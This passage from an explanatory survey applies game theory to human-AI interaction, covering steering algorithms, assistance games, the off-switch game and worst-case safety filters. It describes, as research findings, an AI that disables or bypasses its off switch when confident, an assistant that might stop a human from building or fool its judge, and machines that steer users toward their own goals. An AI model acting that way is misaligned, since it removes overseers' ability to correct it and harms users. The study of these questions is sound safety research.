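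The same method can also serve the human. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, studied a game in which both players have the same cost but only the human knows what it is. The machine guesses the best pair of actions, plays its part, and records the human's response. It then makes its action depend on hers and checks whether she changes her action. If the guess is right, she has no reason to change, because her action is already the best one. If she does change it, the machine corrects its guess. In the simplest version, the error in the machine's own action should in theory halve with each correction once the machine has seen her first response.

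The machine's guesses consistently approached the human's optimum in tests with 80 people on that version and 20 on each of three versions with more dimensions. Like the steering machine, this one experiments with its policy instead of modelling the human's costs. The important difference is that this one ends up minimising the human's cost.

### How far the results reach

These are small, artificial tasks. In the original experiments, each player could only move along a line, sessions lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and everyone received two dollars however well they did. The experimenters also chose the participants' cost functions, so they could calculate the predictions exactly. But people asking an AI system for advice may not know what they want, and their aims may change as they use it.

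A more serious limit on the steering result is that the machine's action was hidden, so participants could not see that they were dealing with a machine that had its own goal. Someone who knew this could choose to do worse for a few trials to teach the machine a policy that suits her, as the strategic users of the film service did by ignoring comedies. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that a human could reason at the same level as the machine, and that the machine could then go a level higher, and so on indefinitely. They didn't observe this, but their set-up gave participants little chance to try.

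*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment on speed to games in which the human, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one. Thirty people played each version. As before, play was near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly, and near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium, where the human's cost is lower, when it adapted quickly. A simulated human and machine that controlled 64 and 128 numbers showed the same shift. No person took part in that simulation, so it shows only that the mathematics works at that size.

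Isa and colleagues then showed another 30 people a grid of shaded dots around the cursor instead of a circle that showed only their current cost. The dots showed what nearby positions would cost if the machine's action stayed the same. This extra information moved people's play back towards Nash, and at the middle speed their costs went up instead of down. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the grid when they found the machine's reactions hard to anticipate. The grid was accurate at every moment, but it left out those reactions. An explanation of an AI system could mislead users in the same way if it describes their options correctly but assumes that the system won't adapt to what they choose.

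Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025) published a journal version of the original study in *Scientific Reports* under the same title. They still claim in the abstract that one algorithm can effectively control people's actions while they respond optimally. The 2024 and 2025 follow-ups come from the same University of Washington group, and no other group seems to have replicated the steering result yet.

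### Matching the concept to the deployment

To choose a concept, ask what each side can hold fixed while the other adjusts, and whether either side allows for the other's reaction.

- If neither side can commit and neither allows for the other's reaction, use Nash. It is a reasonable starting point when the players are alike. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, found that pairs of people in physical games of effort and control mostly reached Nash outcomes.
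- If one side reacts to each action and the other has had time to learn what those reactions are, use Stackelberg with the reacting side as follower. A music player that changes its queue after every skipped song is an example.
- If one side tries out whole policies and keeps those that do best by its own measure, use reverse Stackelberg with that side as leader. This fits a developer that tests several versions of an assistant on its users and releases the one that keeps them talking longest.
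- If both sides keep revising their estimates of how the other reacts, and neither can hold a policy fixed, use consistent conjectures. An autonomous car and a driver who meet every day might fit. The evidence for this concept is thinner, since participants' actions stopped short of its prediction.

All four describe where play ends up, so they are a poor guide to a user's first days with a new system. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* models that earlier period. In its model, a person starts with a mistaken idea of what a robot can do and adapts only partly to what she sees, and the robot has to decide when it is worth revealing its abilities.

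One deployment may need two equilibrium concepts. Within a conversation, the user can lead because the chatbot answers whatever they ask. Across releases, the developer leads because it can compare policies over millions of conversations, while each user responds as well as they can to the current version. A safety assessment that covers only single conversations would use the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium and miss how the developer steers users across releases. The assessment should use the longest time scale on which either side changes its policy.

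When the order of play is unclear, it can help to slow down the system's reactions for some users and see whether their behaviour changes. If it does, they were responding to those reactions, and Nash is the wrong concept for the faster system. If this experiment isn't possible, an analyst can solve the game under each plausible order of play and judge safety by the outcome that is worst for the user. In the quadratic game, that outcome is the Nash equilibrium, at 0.144, even though the machine does better for itself when it leads.

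## Solving the game when the human and the AI share a goal

In the checking game, the developer can gain by being careless, so part of the danger comes from conflicting interests. An assistance game removes that conflict by giving the human and the AI the same payoff function, which only the human knows. Any failure in such a model must therefore have another cause, such as missing information or a mistaken belief about the human.

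### The parts of an assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an assistance game as a stochastic game in which two players both see the state. Three things set it apart from other stochastic games:

- a set Θ of possible goals, one of which, θ, is the human's actual goal and never changes
- a payoff function R(s, h, m; θ), which both players receive when the human does h and the AI does m in state s
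- the probability of each combination of first state and goal, which both players know

Before the first round, chance picks the first state and the goal, and only the human learns the goal. In each round both players act, and each sees what the other did. The AI's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past payoffs, which could reveal the goal.

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goal from her behaviour on the assumption that she acts as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with building an assistant this way. First, if the AI adopts the goal it infers, then after watching someone make coffee every morning it will want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the AI's goal from the start is to serve the human, and it watches her only to learn how. Second, making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone else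 to make it. A good teacher slows down, explains, and shows what to do when something goes wrong, and a model can include such teaching only if it treats the human as a player who can respond to the AI.

### Turning two players into one

Games in which two partners have different information are usually very hard to solve, because each partner must reason about everything the other may have seen. An assistance game is easier because only the human's goal is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with a coordinator like the one in the taxi example. Each round, the coordinator gives the AI an action and the human a rule assigning one action to each possible goal, then updates its belief about the goal from the human's action.

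The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with one decision-maker and a partly hidden state. The number of hidden states is only the number of world states times the number of goals. It also follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the AI's current belief about θ, so the AI doesn't need to remember the whole history.

The smaller problem can still be too large to solve. With three human actions and ten goals, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from in every round. The solution also describes what the players could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the human learned her goal. Real users have made no such agreement, and they can't infer from a shared goal which of several good conventions the AI follows.

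### Why the human teaches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a game in which a human and an AI make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items. The AI watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she acted as if she were alone, she would make two staples, and the AI would conclude that she wants staples.

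| Human makes | Payoff now | AI then makes | Payoff from AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 in the first step to gain 4.1 in the second. The same reasoning holds whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). An AI that expects teaching takes one of each to mean that she cares about both roughly equally, and its best response is still to make 50 of each, so these policies form an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even when other demonstrations would do the task better.

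In another simulation, a human steered a robot around a grid while the robot learned which places she valued. An expert demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration also visited the second-best place. Across 500 randomly chosen goals, the robot behaved better after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones. It did best when it expected the human to be fairly rational but not perfect. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, it could not distinguish between the many goals that would produce the same path.

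The AI can also act to learn the human's goal. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) models the AI as a Stackelberg leader, which commits to its policy first. In one example, the AI unlocks doors in a maze and the human walks to a target that only she knows. Her route depends on which doors are open, so the AI can learn more by varying which ones it unlocks. The paper shows that the AI can learn the goal efficiently when its policies strongly affect how the state changes. An AI with a different goal could use the same control over her options to steer her.

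### When one round of reasoning is enough

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify games that can be solved with a little reasoning about teaching, without solving the whole POMDP. In their example, a human and an AI have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the shared payoff and each wrong one subtracts 1.

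| Human's block | AI's block | Payoff if she wants wide | Payoff if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

A literal AI assumes that she acts as if she were alone. It therefore expects someone who wants the wide shape always to choose the side, and someone who wants the tall shape to choose either position equally often. Let b be its initial probability that she wants the wide shape. After seeing a block at the side, it raises this to

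b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the new probability is only 1/3, so the AI puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the AI is certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it from the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, she cannot get the wide shape, even though the AI is trying to help her and she makes no mistakes.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a pragmatic AI, which interprets her action as teaching. It models a human who knows she is dealing with a literal AI whose responses are slightly random. If that human wants the tall shape, she puts her block on top, because this removes all doubt. A block at the side must then mean she wants the wide shape, whatever b was.

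This works in general under two conditions. No action may be the best way to teach more than one goal, and the pair must still be able to get as much reward as they would have if the AI had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the pragmatic AI and the teaching human are then in an optimal equilibrium of the whole game, however many rounds remain. The time needed to find this equilibrium grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. The paperclip game meets neither condition, since it has far more goals than actions and teaching reduces the pair's reward.

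The human's incentive depends heavily on the assumed randomness in the AI's responses. At b = 0.2, a literal AI that never deviated would build the tall shape either way, so the imagined human would have no reason to prefer either action. With the paper's randomness setting of 1, someone who wants the wide shape gains about 0.92 by choosing the side instead of the top. If the AI's responses are ten times more sensitive to payoffs, she gains less than 0.003. The proof still holds because a perfectly rational human acts on any difference, however small. A real user probably wouldn't notice such a small difference, and somebody would have to tell her the convention.

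One objection to pragmatic AI is that it fails when people aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even if its model of the human is wrong, a pragmatic AI responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. In the block game, if people act as if they were alone, whether a pragmatic AI does better depends on the accuracy of its prior belief about which shape they want. If 20% of them want the wide shape, as the AI believes, a literal AI earns 1.6 on average and a pragmatic one earns 1.2, because it misreads half of the people who want the tall shape. If 80% want the wide shape but the AI still believes 20% do, the literal AI earns 0.4 and the pragmatic one earns 1.8. A pragmatic AI therefore protects better against a wrong prior, but a literal AI is better when the prior is right and users don't know the convention. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's tests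 involved no human participants, so they can't show which case is more common.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether an AI that shares the human's goal would let her switch it off. The AI is considering an action worth U to both players. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let her decide. She knows U, but the AI has only a belief about it.

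Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the AI waits and the human never makes a mistake, she allows the action only when it is good, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The difference of 4 is the average harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

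Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. This threshold is no coincidence, because 0.4 is also the probability that the AI would be wrong if it acted at once. More generally, if the AI believes that the action is good with probability p, and p is at least 1/2, it should wait only if e is below 1 − p. In the next table, the human is wrong 5% of the time.

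| AI's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 0.97 | 9.4 | 9.2 |

An AI that keeps learning about its user will therefore stop deferring to her once it believes it makes fewer mistakes than she does. Sometimes people would want this. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the AI makes this comparison using its own beliefs, so the off switch is least secure when the AI is wrongly confident.

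For a belief about U that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they find that

gain from waiting = σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

The slope is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U. A correction is any decision that overrides the AI's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in her decision, which is zero if the AI is certain about U or if her decisions have nothing to do with U. The last term is what the AI would expect to lose if corrections came at random.

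A mistaken belief can substantially lower the payoff. Suppose the true probability that the action is good is 0.6 and the human errs 5% of the time. If the AI puts the probability at 0.97, or thinks that she errs 45% of the time, it acts at once and gets 2 instead of the 5.5 it would get by waiting. The opposite mistake loses less in this example. If she errs 45% of the time and the AI thinks she errs 5% of the time, it waits and gets 1.5 instead of 2.

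One remedy is to make the AI less sure of itself, but this can also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it choose worse actions, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between the AI's uncertainty and the human's irrationality. A designer who cares more about preventing harm than about average payoff could accept the loss of usefulness, or make the off switch a constraint that the AI's beliefs can't override.

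Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the AI can learn about U only from the human's decision. If the AI could disable the switch, learn U in some other way and then decide, it would get 6, compared with 5.5 from waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time. This limitation is more serious in repeated interaction, because the AI can also learn about U from the record of past requests and complaints.

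### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI has code for deleting files, and the human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the human knows the version, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code yields a payoff of 0.

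| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code yields −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it yields 2. The average payoff over both versions is then 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 7/4. This is the best the two can do, so an AI with the right goal acts without consulting a perfectly rational human half of the time.

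Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer in optimal play if it knows nothing relevant beyond what the human knows, and that it never needs to defer if the human knows nothing relevant beyond what the AI knows. They also prove that between these extremes, the AI doesn't always defer more as the human learns more.

A variation on their example (with invented numbers) shows why. It adds a version 3.0, on which either kind of code yields −1, and makes modern code yield −4 on version 1.0. All six combinations are equally likely. If the human can tell only whether she has version 3.0, the AI should always wait and she should refuse only on version 3.0, for an average payoff of 0.5. If she can tell all three versions apart and the AI still always waits, she should also refuse on version 1.0, because modern code does so much damage there, and the average rises to 0.67. But she then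 also blocks legacy code that would have worked on version 1.0, so the AI can raise the average to 1 by running legacy code without asking. Giving the human better information has made both players better off but weakened her control.

One possible solution to this problem is for the AI to tell the human what it knows. If it could tell her which kind of code it has, she could make every decision herself, and the average in the original example would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that one player can safely make all the decisions whenever the other can communicate everything it has observed. Partial communication is less reliable, and in some games it makes the AI defer less. A summary that omits some of what the AI has seen may therefore be worse for oversight than it looks, even if everything in it is true.

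All these results assume that asking the human does not itself lower the payoff. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original conclusions depend on this assumption. In the numerical example above, a human who makes no mistakes adds 4 to the payoff by deciding, so the AI should act without asking if interrupting her would lower the payoff by more than 4.

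### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

So far, the players have started with the right policies. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask whether the players can learn those policies in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each of T rounds, the human has a preference that the assistant can't see. She acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same payoff, between 0 and 1. Her preference can change from round to round. The assistant sees the payoff after each round, which the AI in the original game could not do.

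They measure success by assistance regret, which is

α × (total payoff of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total payoff the players earned),

where the best pair is the one that somebody could have picked with hindsight, and α is the share of its payoff that the players are trying to match. Their algorithms achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not an error rate.

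Checking every pair of policies is impractical, because ten preferences and five actions on each side already give 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this by using diminishing returns. The assistant's policy sets one response to each of the human's actions, so it in effect gives her a menu from which she picks whatever suits her current preference. An extra item adds less when the menu is already good. Fast methods for problems with this structure guarantee 63% of the best result. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share with regret per round that becomes negligible, unless RP equals NP, and most computer scientists believe these two classes of problem are different.

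The players also have no one to coordinate them. In the proposed solution, the human runs an algorithm that plans for both players, and she follows her own part of the plan. She rarely changes her policy, and the assistant uses a learning method that can adapt when she does. Regret then grows no faster than about T^(3/4). If the two agree in advance on a code that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, regret grows no faster than about T^(1/2), which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. To halve the bound on regret per round, the players need about 16 times as many rounds without the code and about four times as many with it.

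A person who uses an assistant at work won't run this algorithm, so the result shows what is possible if people are very disciplined. The result also requires preferences that don't depend on earlier rounds. The paper proves that learning faces fundamental limits when they do, which matters for AI systems that change what people want. The guarantee covers only the average payoff, so if the best policies earn 1 in every round, the players can meet it while earning nothing in 37% of rounds.

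### An assistant in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a much larger game. A human builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to both players' reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

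A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the assistant might then learn to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. In that case, a small change to the payoff, made to speed up learning, would bring the assistant into conflict with a human whose goal it had shared.

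AssistanceZero instead separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. A search procedure then uses these predictions to test sequences of actions. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions the human took from 200 to 158, while the best version of PPO built about 7%.

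Laidlaw and colleagues compared several kinds of simulated human, because the simulation had to resemble real people. After ten minutes, real participants building alone had finished 80% of a house. A model that maximised the payoff had finished all of it, and one that imitated recordings of five people had finished 41%. The best model combined imitation with planning and finished 75%. The researchers also tested each assistant with simulated humans it hadn't trained with, and assistants trained with the combined model were generally the most helpful. This partly addresses the worry about wrong models of human error, although such tests cover only the models that researchers thought to include.

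Sixteen people then built the same house several times, after a practice round. They worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that had learned to imitate a human expert, and with the expert, in random order and without being told which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections, since it often removed other blocks of the same kind after they had removed one or two wrong ones.

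This is good evidence that an assistant can use people's actions to infer a complicated goal. It is weaker evidence about the full game, because the assistant learned a best response to a model of the human that didn't adapt to it during training. The participants could also see the finished house on screen, so they knew exactly what they wanted. The study didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off, and it didn't include an assistant trained with human feedback on its behaviour, which is the usual method for chatbots.

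Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to apply the idea to language models. Messages would be the actions, one model would play a user with a task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For a coding assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests, some hidden from the user. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and to fix bugs that the user hadn't noticed. It could still gain by fooling the judge, though not by fooling the user, so the proposal's safety depends on how good the judge is.

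### Several people, one assistant

When an AI has more than one user, it no longer shares the same goal with each of them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that watches several people, infers what each wants, and maximises a combined measure such as the sum of their payoffs. Each person cares only about her own payoff, so she may gain by misleading the AI.

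Suppose, in this invented example, that five colleagues share an assistant that orders lunch. Each colleague first orders her own lunch ten times. The assistant then orders the most popular cuisine for everyone, breaking ties at random. Two colleagues always choose Italian food and two always choose Mexican. Ann, the fifth, values Thai food at 0.5, Italian at 0.4 and Mexican at 0.1. If she orders Thai, Italian and Mexican tie, and she expects 0.25 from each later lunch. If she pretends to prefer Italian, it wins and she gets 0.4.

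Fickinger and colleagues use theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that better design can't remove this problem in general. Suppose the AI's later actions matter much more to people than their own demonstrations do, and the system doesn't use randomness. For every person to have a policy that is best whatever the others do, the system must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. Adding randomness helps little. In a simulation with two people and a standard method for inferring goals, one person did best by being honest when the other's preferences were similar to hers, and by misleading the AI when they were very different.

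Fickinger and colleagues respond by having people demonstrate their preferences while actually using the system, so that they have to live with what they choose. They argue that this reduces the number of cases in which people gain by misreporting. Ann loses 0.1 on each of the ten lunches at which she pretends, or 1 in total, and gains 0.15 on each later one, so she comes out ahead only if the assistant goes on to order at least seven lunches. She therefore has a strong reason to pretend if the assistant learns from people for two weeks and then acts for them for a year, and much less reason if it regularly hands the choice back to them.

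## Guaranteeing safety against a range of human behaviour

In an assistance game, the AI can still do harm if its beliefs about the human are wrong. A worst-case safety game does not rely on those beliefs. The designer lists everything the human might do in each situation, and the AI has to avoid failure whichever of these actions the human takes. Engineers already analyse aircraft and cars this way. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, extend the method to chatbots and other systems whose effects depend on how people respond. They put what people value in the payoff function and treat what people need, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, as a constraint.

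### The parts of the game

The game keeps track of three things. The world state covers facts such as whether a microwave is on. The human's internal state covers her beliefs and intentions. The AI's internal state, z, is its own summary of the interaction, which for a chatbot can be a numerical encoding of the conversation. All three change in response to what both players do, but the AI has direct access only to z, so the analysis uses z alone. It needs four more definitions:

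- The failure set contains every z in which the AI judges that the human may have lost something she critically needs.
- The safety margin ℓ(z) measures how far z is from failure, and is negative inside the failure set.
- The allowed actions are everything the designer assumes the human might do when the AI's internal state is z.
- The safe set contains every z from which some AI policy avoids failure for ever, whatever allowed actions the human takes.

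Bajcsy and Fisac describe four sources of the failure set. Developers can write rules that apply to everyone, and a language model may contain common-sense knowledge of what hurts people. Users can state personal needs, such as a severe allergy, and the AI may infer others from their behaviour, such as the need to avoid a distressing topic.

The value V(z) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the AI tries to keep the margin as large as possible and the human tries to make it as small as possible. The safe set is therefore every z with V(z) ≥ 0. A single failure decides the result, whereas in the earlier games a player could make up for a bad round with later good ones.

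The value satisfies the Isaacs equation, named after the mathematician Rufus Isaacs:

V(z) = max over m, min over allowed h, of min{ ℓ(z), E[V(z′)] },

where m is the AI's action, h is the human's, and z′ is the AI's next internal state. The AI acts, the human gives the worst allowed response, and the value is either the current margin or the value of what follows, whichever is lower. This makes it a zero-sum game, although the opponent is imaginary and the real human may be perfectly friendly.

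E averages the value over what the AI might observe next, which weakens the guarantee. If the next observation leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8, even though one time in ten the AI can no longer guarantee safety. A strict guarantee would have to use the worst observation instead of the average.

### A metal bowl in three states

In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. It tells her to take a bowl, and she later puts a metal one in the microwave. The version here has three states with invented margins: the start (2), the metal bowl in her hand (1), and the microwave on with the bowl inside (−1). At the start, the child either picks up the metal bowl, or leaves it and stays at the start. Once she is holding it, she either microwaves it, or puts it down and returns to the start. The microwave state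 is permanent. In each round, the AI gives either an ordinary instruction or an explicit warning about metal.

In the first case, the child may ignore any advice. The AI's message then makes no difference, and each state's value is the lowest margin the child can reach. The table shows how these values change as the AI looks further ahead.

| Rounds ahead | Start | Bowl in hand | Microwave on |
|---|---|---|---|
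| 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 or more | −1 | −1 | −1 |

No state is safe, although an AI that looked only one round ahead would classify the start as safe. Refusing to answer doesn't help, because the child can use the microwave without being told to. Every message has a value of −1, so the result gives the AI no reason to prefer one to another. To make the start safe, the designer would have to give the AI some other power, such as control of the microwave, or assume something about the child.

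Now suppose that the child always heeds an explicit warning. If the AI warns her at the start, she leaves the metal bowl alone, and if it warns her later, she puts the bowl down. With only this assumption changed, the values become 2, 1 and −1, so the first two states are safe.

Under this assumption, the AI doesn't need to warn her at the start. At worst, an ordinary instruction leads to her holding the bowl, and that state has a value of 1 because a warning can still stop her. If she heeds warnings only before she picks up the bowl, the value of that state falls to −1 and the AI has to warn her at the start. This is closer to Bajcsy and Fisac's recommendation to specify a microwave-safe bowl from the beginning.

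Real children sometimes ignore warnings. Suppose this child ignores one in 20, independently each time, and microwaves the metal bowl unless she heeds a warning. An AI that waits until the last moment to warn her fails 5% of the time, while one that warns her at both points fails 0.25% of the time. The worst-case game can't represent this difference, because neither AI is safe if the game allows her to ignore warnings, and both are safe if it doesn't.

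### The safety filter

An AI that thought only about safety would be too cautious to be useful. A safety filter lets the AI's ordinary task policy run and intervenes only when it has to. Bajcsy and Fisac's filter has three parts:

- a fallback policy, which tries only to avoid failure
- a monitor, which predicts whether the fallback policy could still avoid failure after the action that the AI proposes
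- an intervention rule, which lets the action through if the monitor approves it and otherwise replaces it, for example with the fallback policy's action

They prove that if the monitor judges the first state safe under the fallback policy, the filtered AI never enters the failure set, whatever its task policy is and whatever allowed actions the human takes. The filter only lets through actions that leave the fallback policy able to avoid failure, so the fallback policy always takes over from a state it can handle. The guarantee still holds with a poor fallback policy, but such a policy can avoid failure from fewer states, so the filter has to intervene more often. The ideal fallback is the AI's best policy in the worst-case game, because it gives the task policy as much freedom as safety permits.

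The same design can correct a person's actions. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies a safety filter to AI-assisted motor racing.

The theorem depends heavily on the AI's model of the interaction, because it guarantees only that the AI's internal state stays outside the set of states the AI classifies as failures. Suppose the child swaps a glass bowl for a metal one without telling the chatbot. If the chatbot's internal state still represents the bowl as glass, the microwave can catch fire while the theorem's conclusion remains true. For the guarantee to cover what happens in the kitchen, the AI must keep track of everything that might be true, predict correctly how the interaction could develop, and recognise failure when it happens.

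Bajcsy and Fisac accept that filters made from neural networks will probably offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare disasters would remain possible. They also give examples, which they call anecdotal, of GPT-4 identifying the danger of a metal bowl in a microwave and possible hazards in a conversation about popcorn.

### Better bounds on human action

The designer has to allow for enough human actions that the guarantee covers what people will do, but not so many that the AI can hardly do anything. Several robotics papers try to find a better bound on this set of actions.

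*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the bound on the human's behaviour during the interaction. In one example, a robot car merges into a roundabout near a human driver. A standard worst-case monitor takes over whenever the driver could force a collision within two seconds, using any steering and acceleration her car allows. The monitor may therefore stop the robot from merging even when she is making room.

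Tian and colleagues' monitor ignores manoeuvres that a human driver is very unlikely to make under a Stackelberg model of driving. It uses her recent driving to infer whether she is leading or following and how well the model fits her. If the fit is poor, the monitor goes back to guarding against almost everything her car can do.

In simulations of the roundabout with a driver who fitted the model, the new monitor overrode the robot 4.7% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the standard one. With a distracted driver who didn't fit the model, the figures were 41.7% and 42.1%. The robot never hit the driver under either monitor, but each test had only 20 interactions, and zero collisions in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Without the check on the model's fit, the robot hit the distracted driver in 25% of interactions.

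Tian and colleagues also applied both monitors to 200 recorded encounters between real drivers. Their monitor flagged fewer encounters as unsafe than the standard one did, but real drivers still broke its limits. Even a version that was given the human driver's next action in advance was more cautious than real drivers.

A robot can also influence what the human does. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) uses this influence to make the robot faster. In the paper's simulation, a human arm and a robot arm reach for mugs and bottles on a table. The human tends to switch to a mug if the robot goes for the bottle she wanted. The paper's method, SLIDE, predicts how her movements depend on the robot's plan, then trains the robot against an adversary that can make only the movements predicted to be likely.

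Of the game's 39 dimensions, 24 describe the arms and the scene and 15 describe the robot's beliefs about the human. Traditional numerical methods can't handle a game this large, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to find an approximate solution. They ran 1,000 trials with each controller.

| Controller | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety control | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
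| Full worst case | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predictions that ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 27% faster than the full worst-case controller, and the difference in their collisions could be due to chance. When the simulated human instead went for whatever the robot seemed to be aiming for, SLIDE's collision rate doubled to 3.8%, because its predictions came from people who did the opposite. Even the full worst-case controller had 14 collisions. An exact solution would have none from a safe start, so either some trials began outside the safe set or the learned solution was wrong in places.

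In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, Christie and Losey (2025) let the designer directly set a bound, λ, on how far the human's path may differ from the robot's prediction. The robot plans as a Stackelberg leader, assuming the human will respond in the worst way within that bound. The cost it can guarantee under this assumption is the game's upper value.

To find a plan quickly, Christie and Losey first solve a simplified game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They then randomly change the human's path to find worse responses, and the robot's plan to find a better one. The search has limited time, so it can miss the worst response. In simulations, a larger λ led to fewer collisions but longer routes.

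In another test of the method, 24 people built a Lego tower while a drone circled the room. Each person spent five minutes with the new controller and five with an older one based on repeated linear-quadratic approximations. With the new controller, the drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often, and people rated it as safer. The reported statistical tests of the drone's behaviour have 86 degrees of freedom, which is too many for 24 people unless the analysis counted several trials per person as independent. This probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

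### Filters for language models

A language model that can spend money or drive a car needs to avoid harmful outcomes as well as harmful text. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that most guardrails only detect and block harmful outputs. Blocking can be dangerous, because a car heading for an obstacle will crash if the AI refuses to steer. Their filter therefore learns a fallback policy as well as a monitor. It defines failure by real-world outcomes, such as the user's bank balance falling below her monthly living costs.

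In simulations of driving, online shopping and advising a driver, the filter reportedly detected danger more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels or on outcomes one step ahead, without making the AI worse at its tasks. The same filter can protect different language models without access to their weights.

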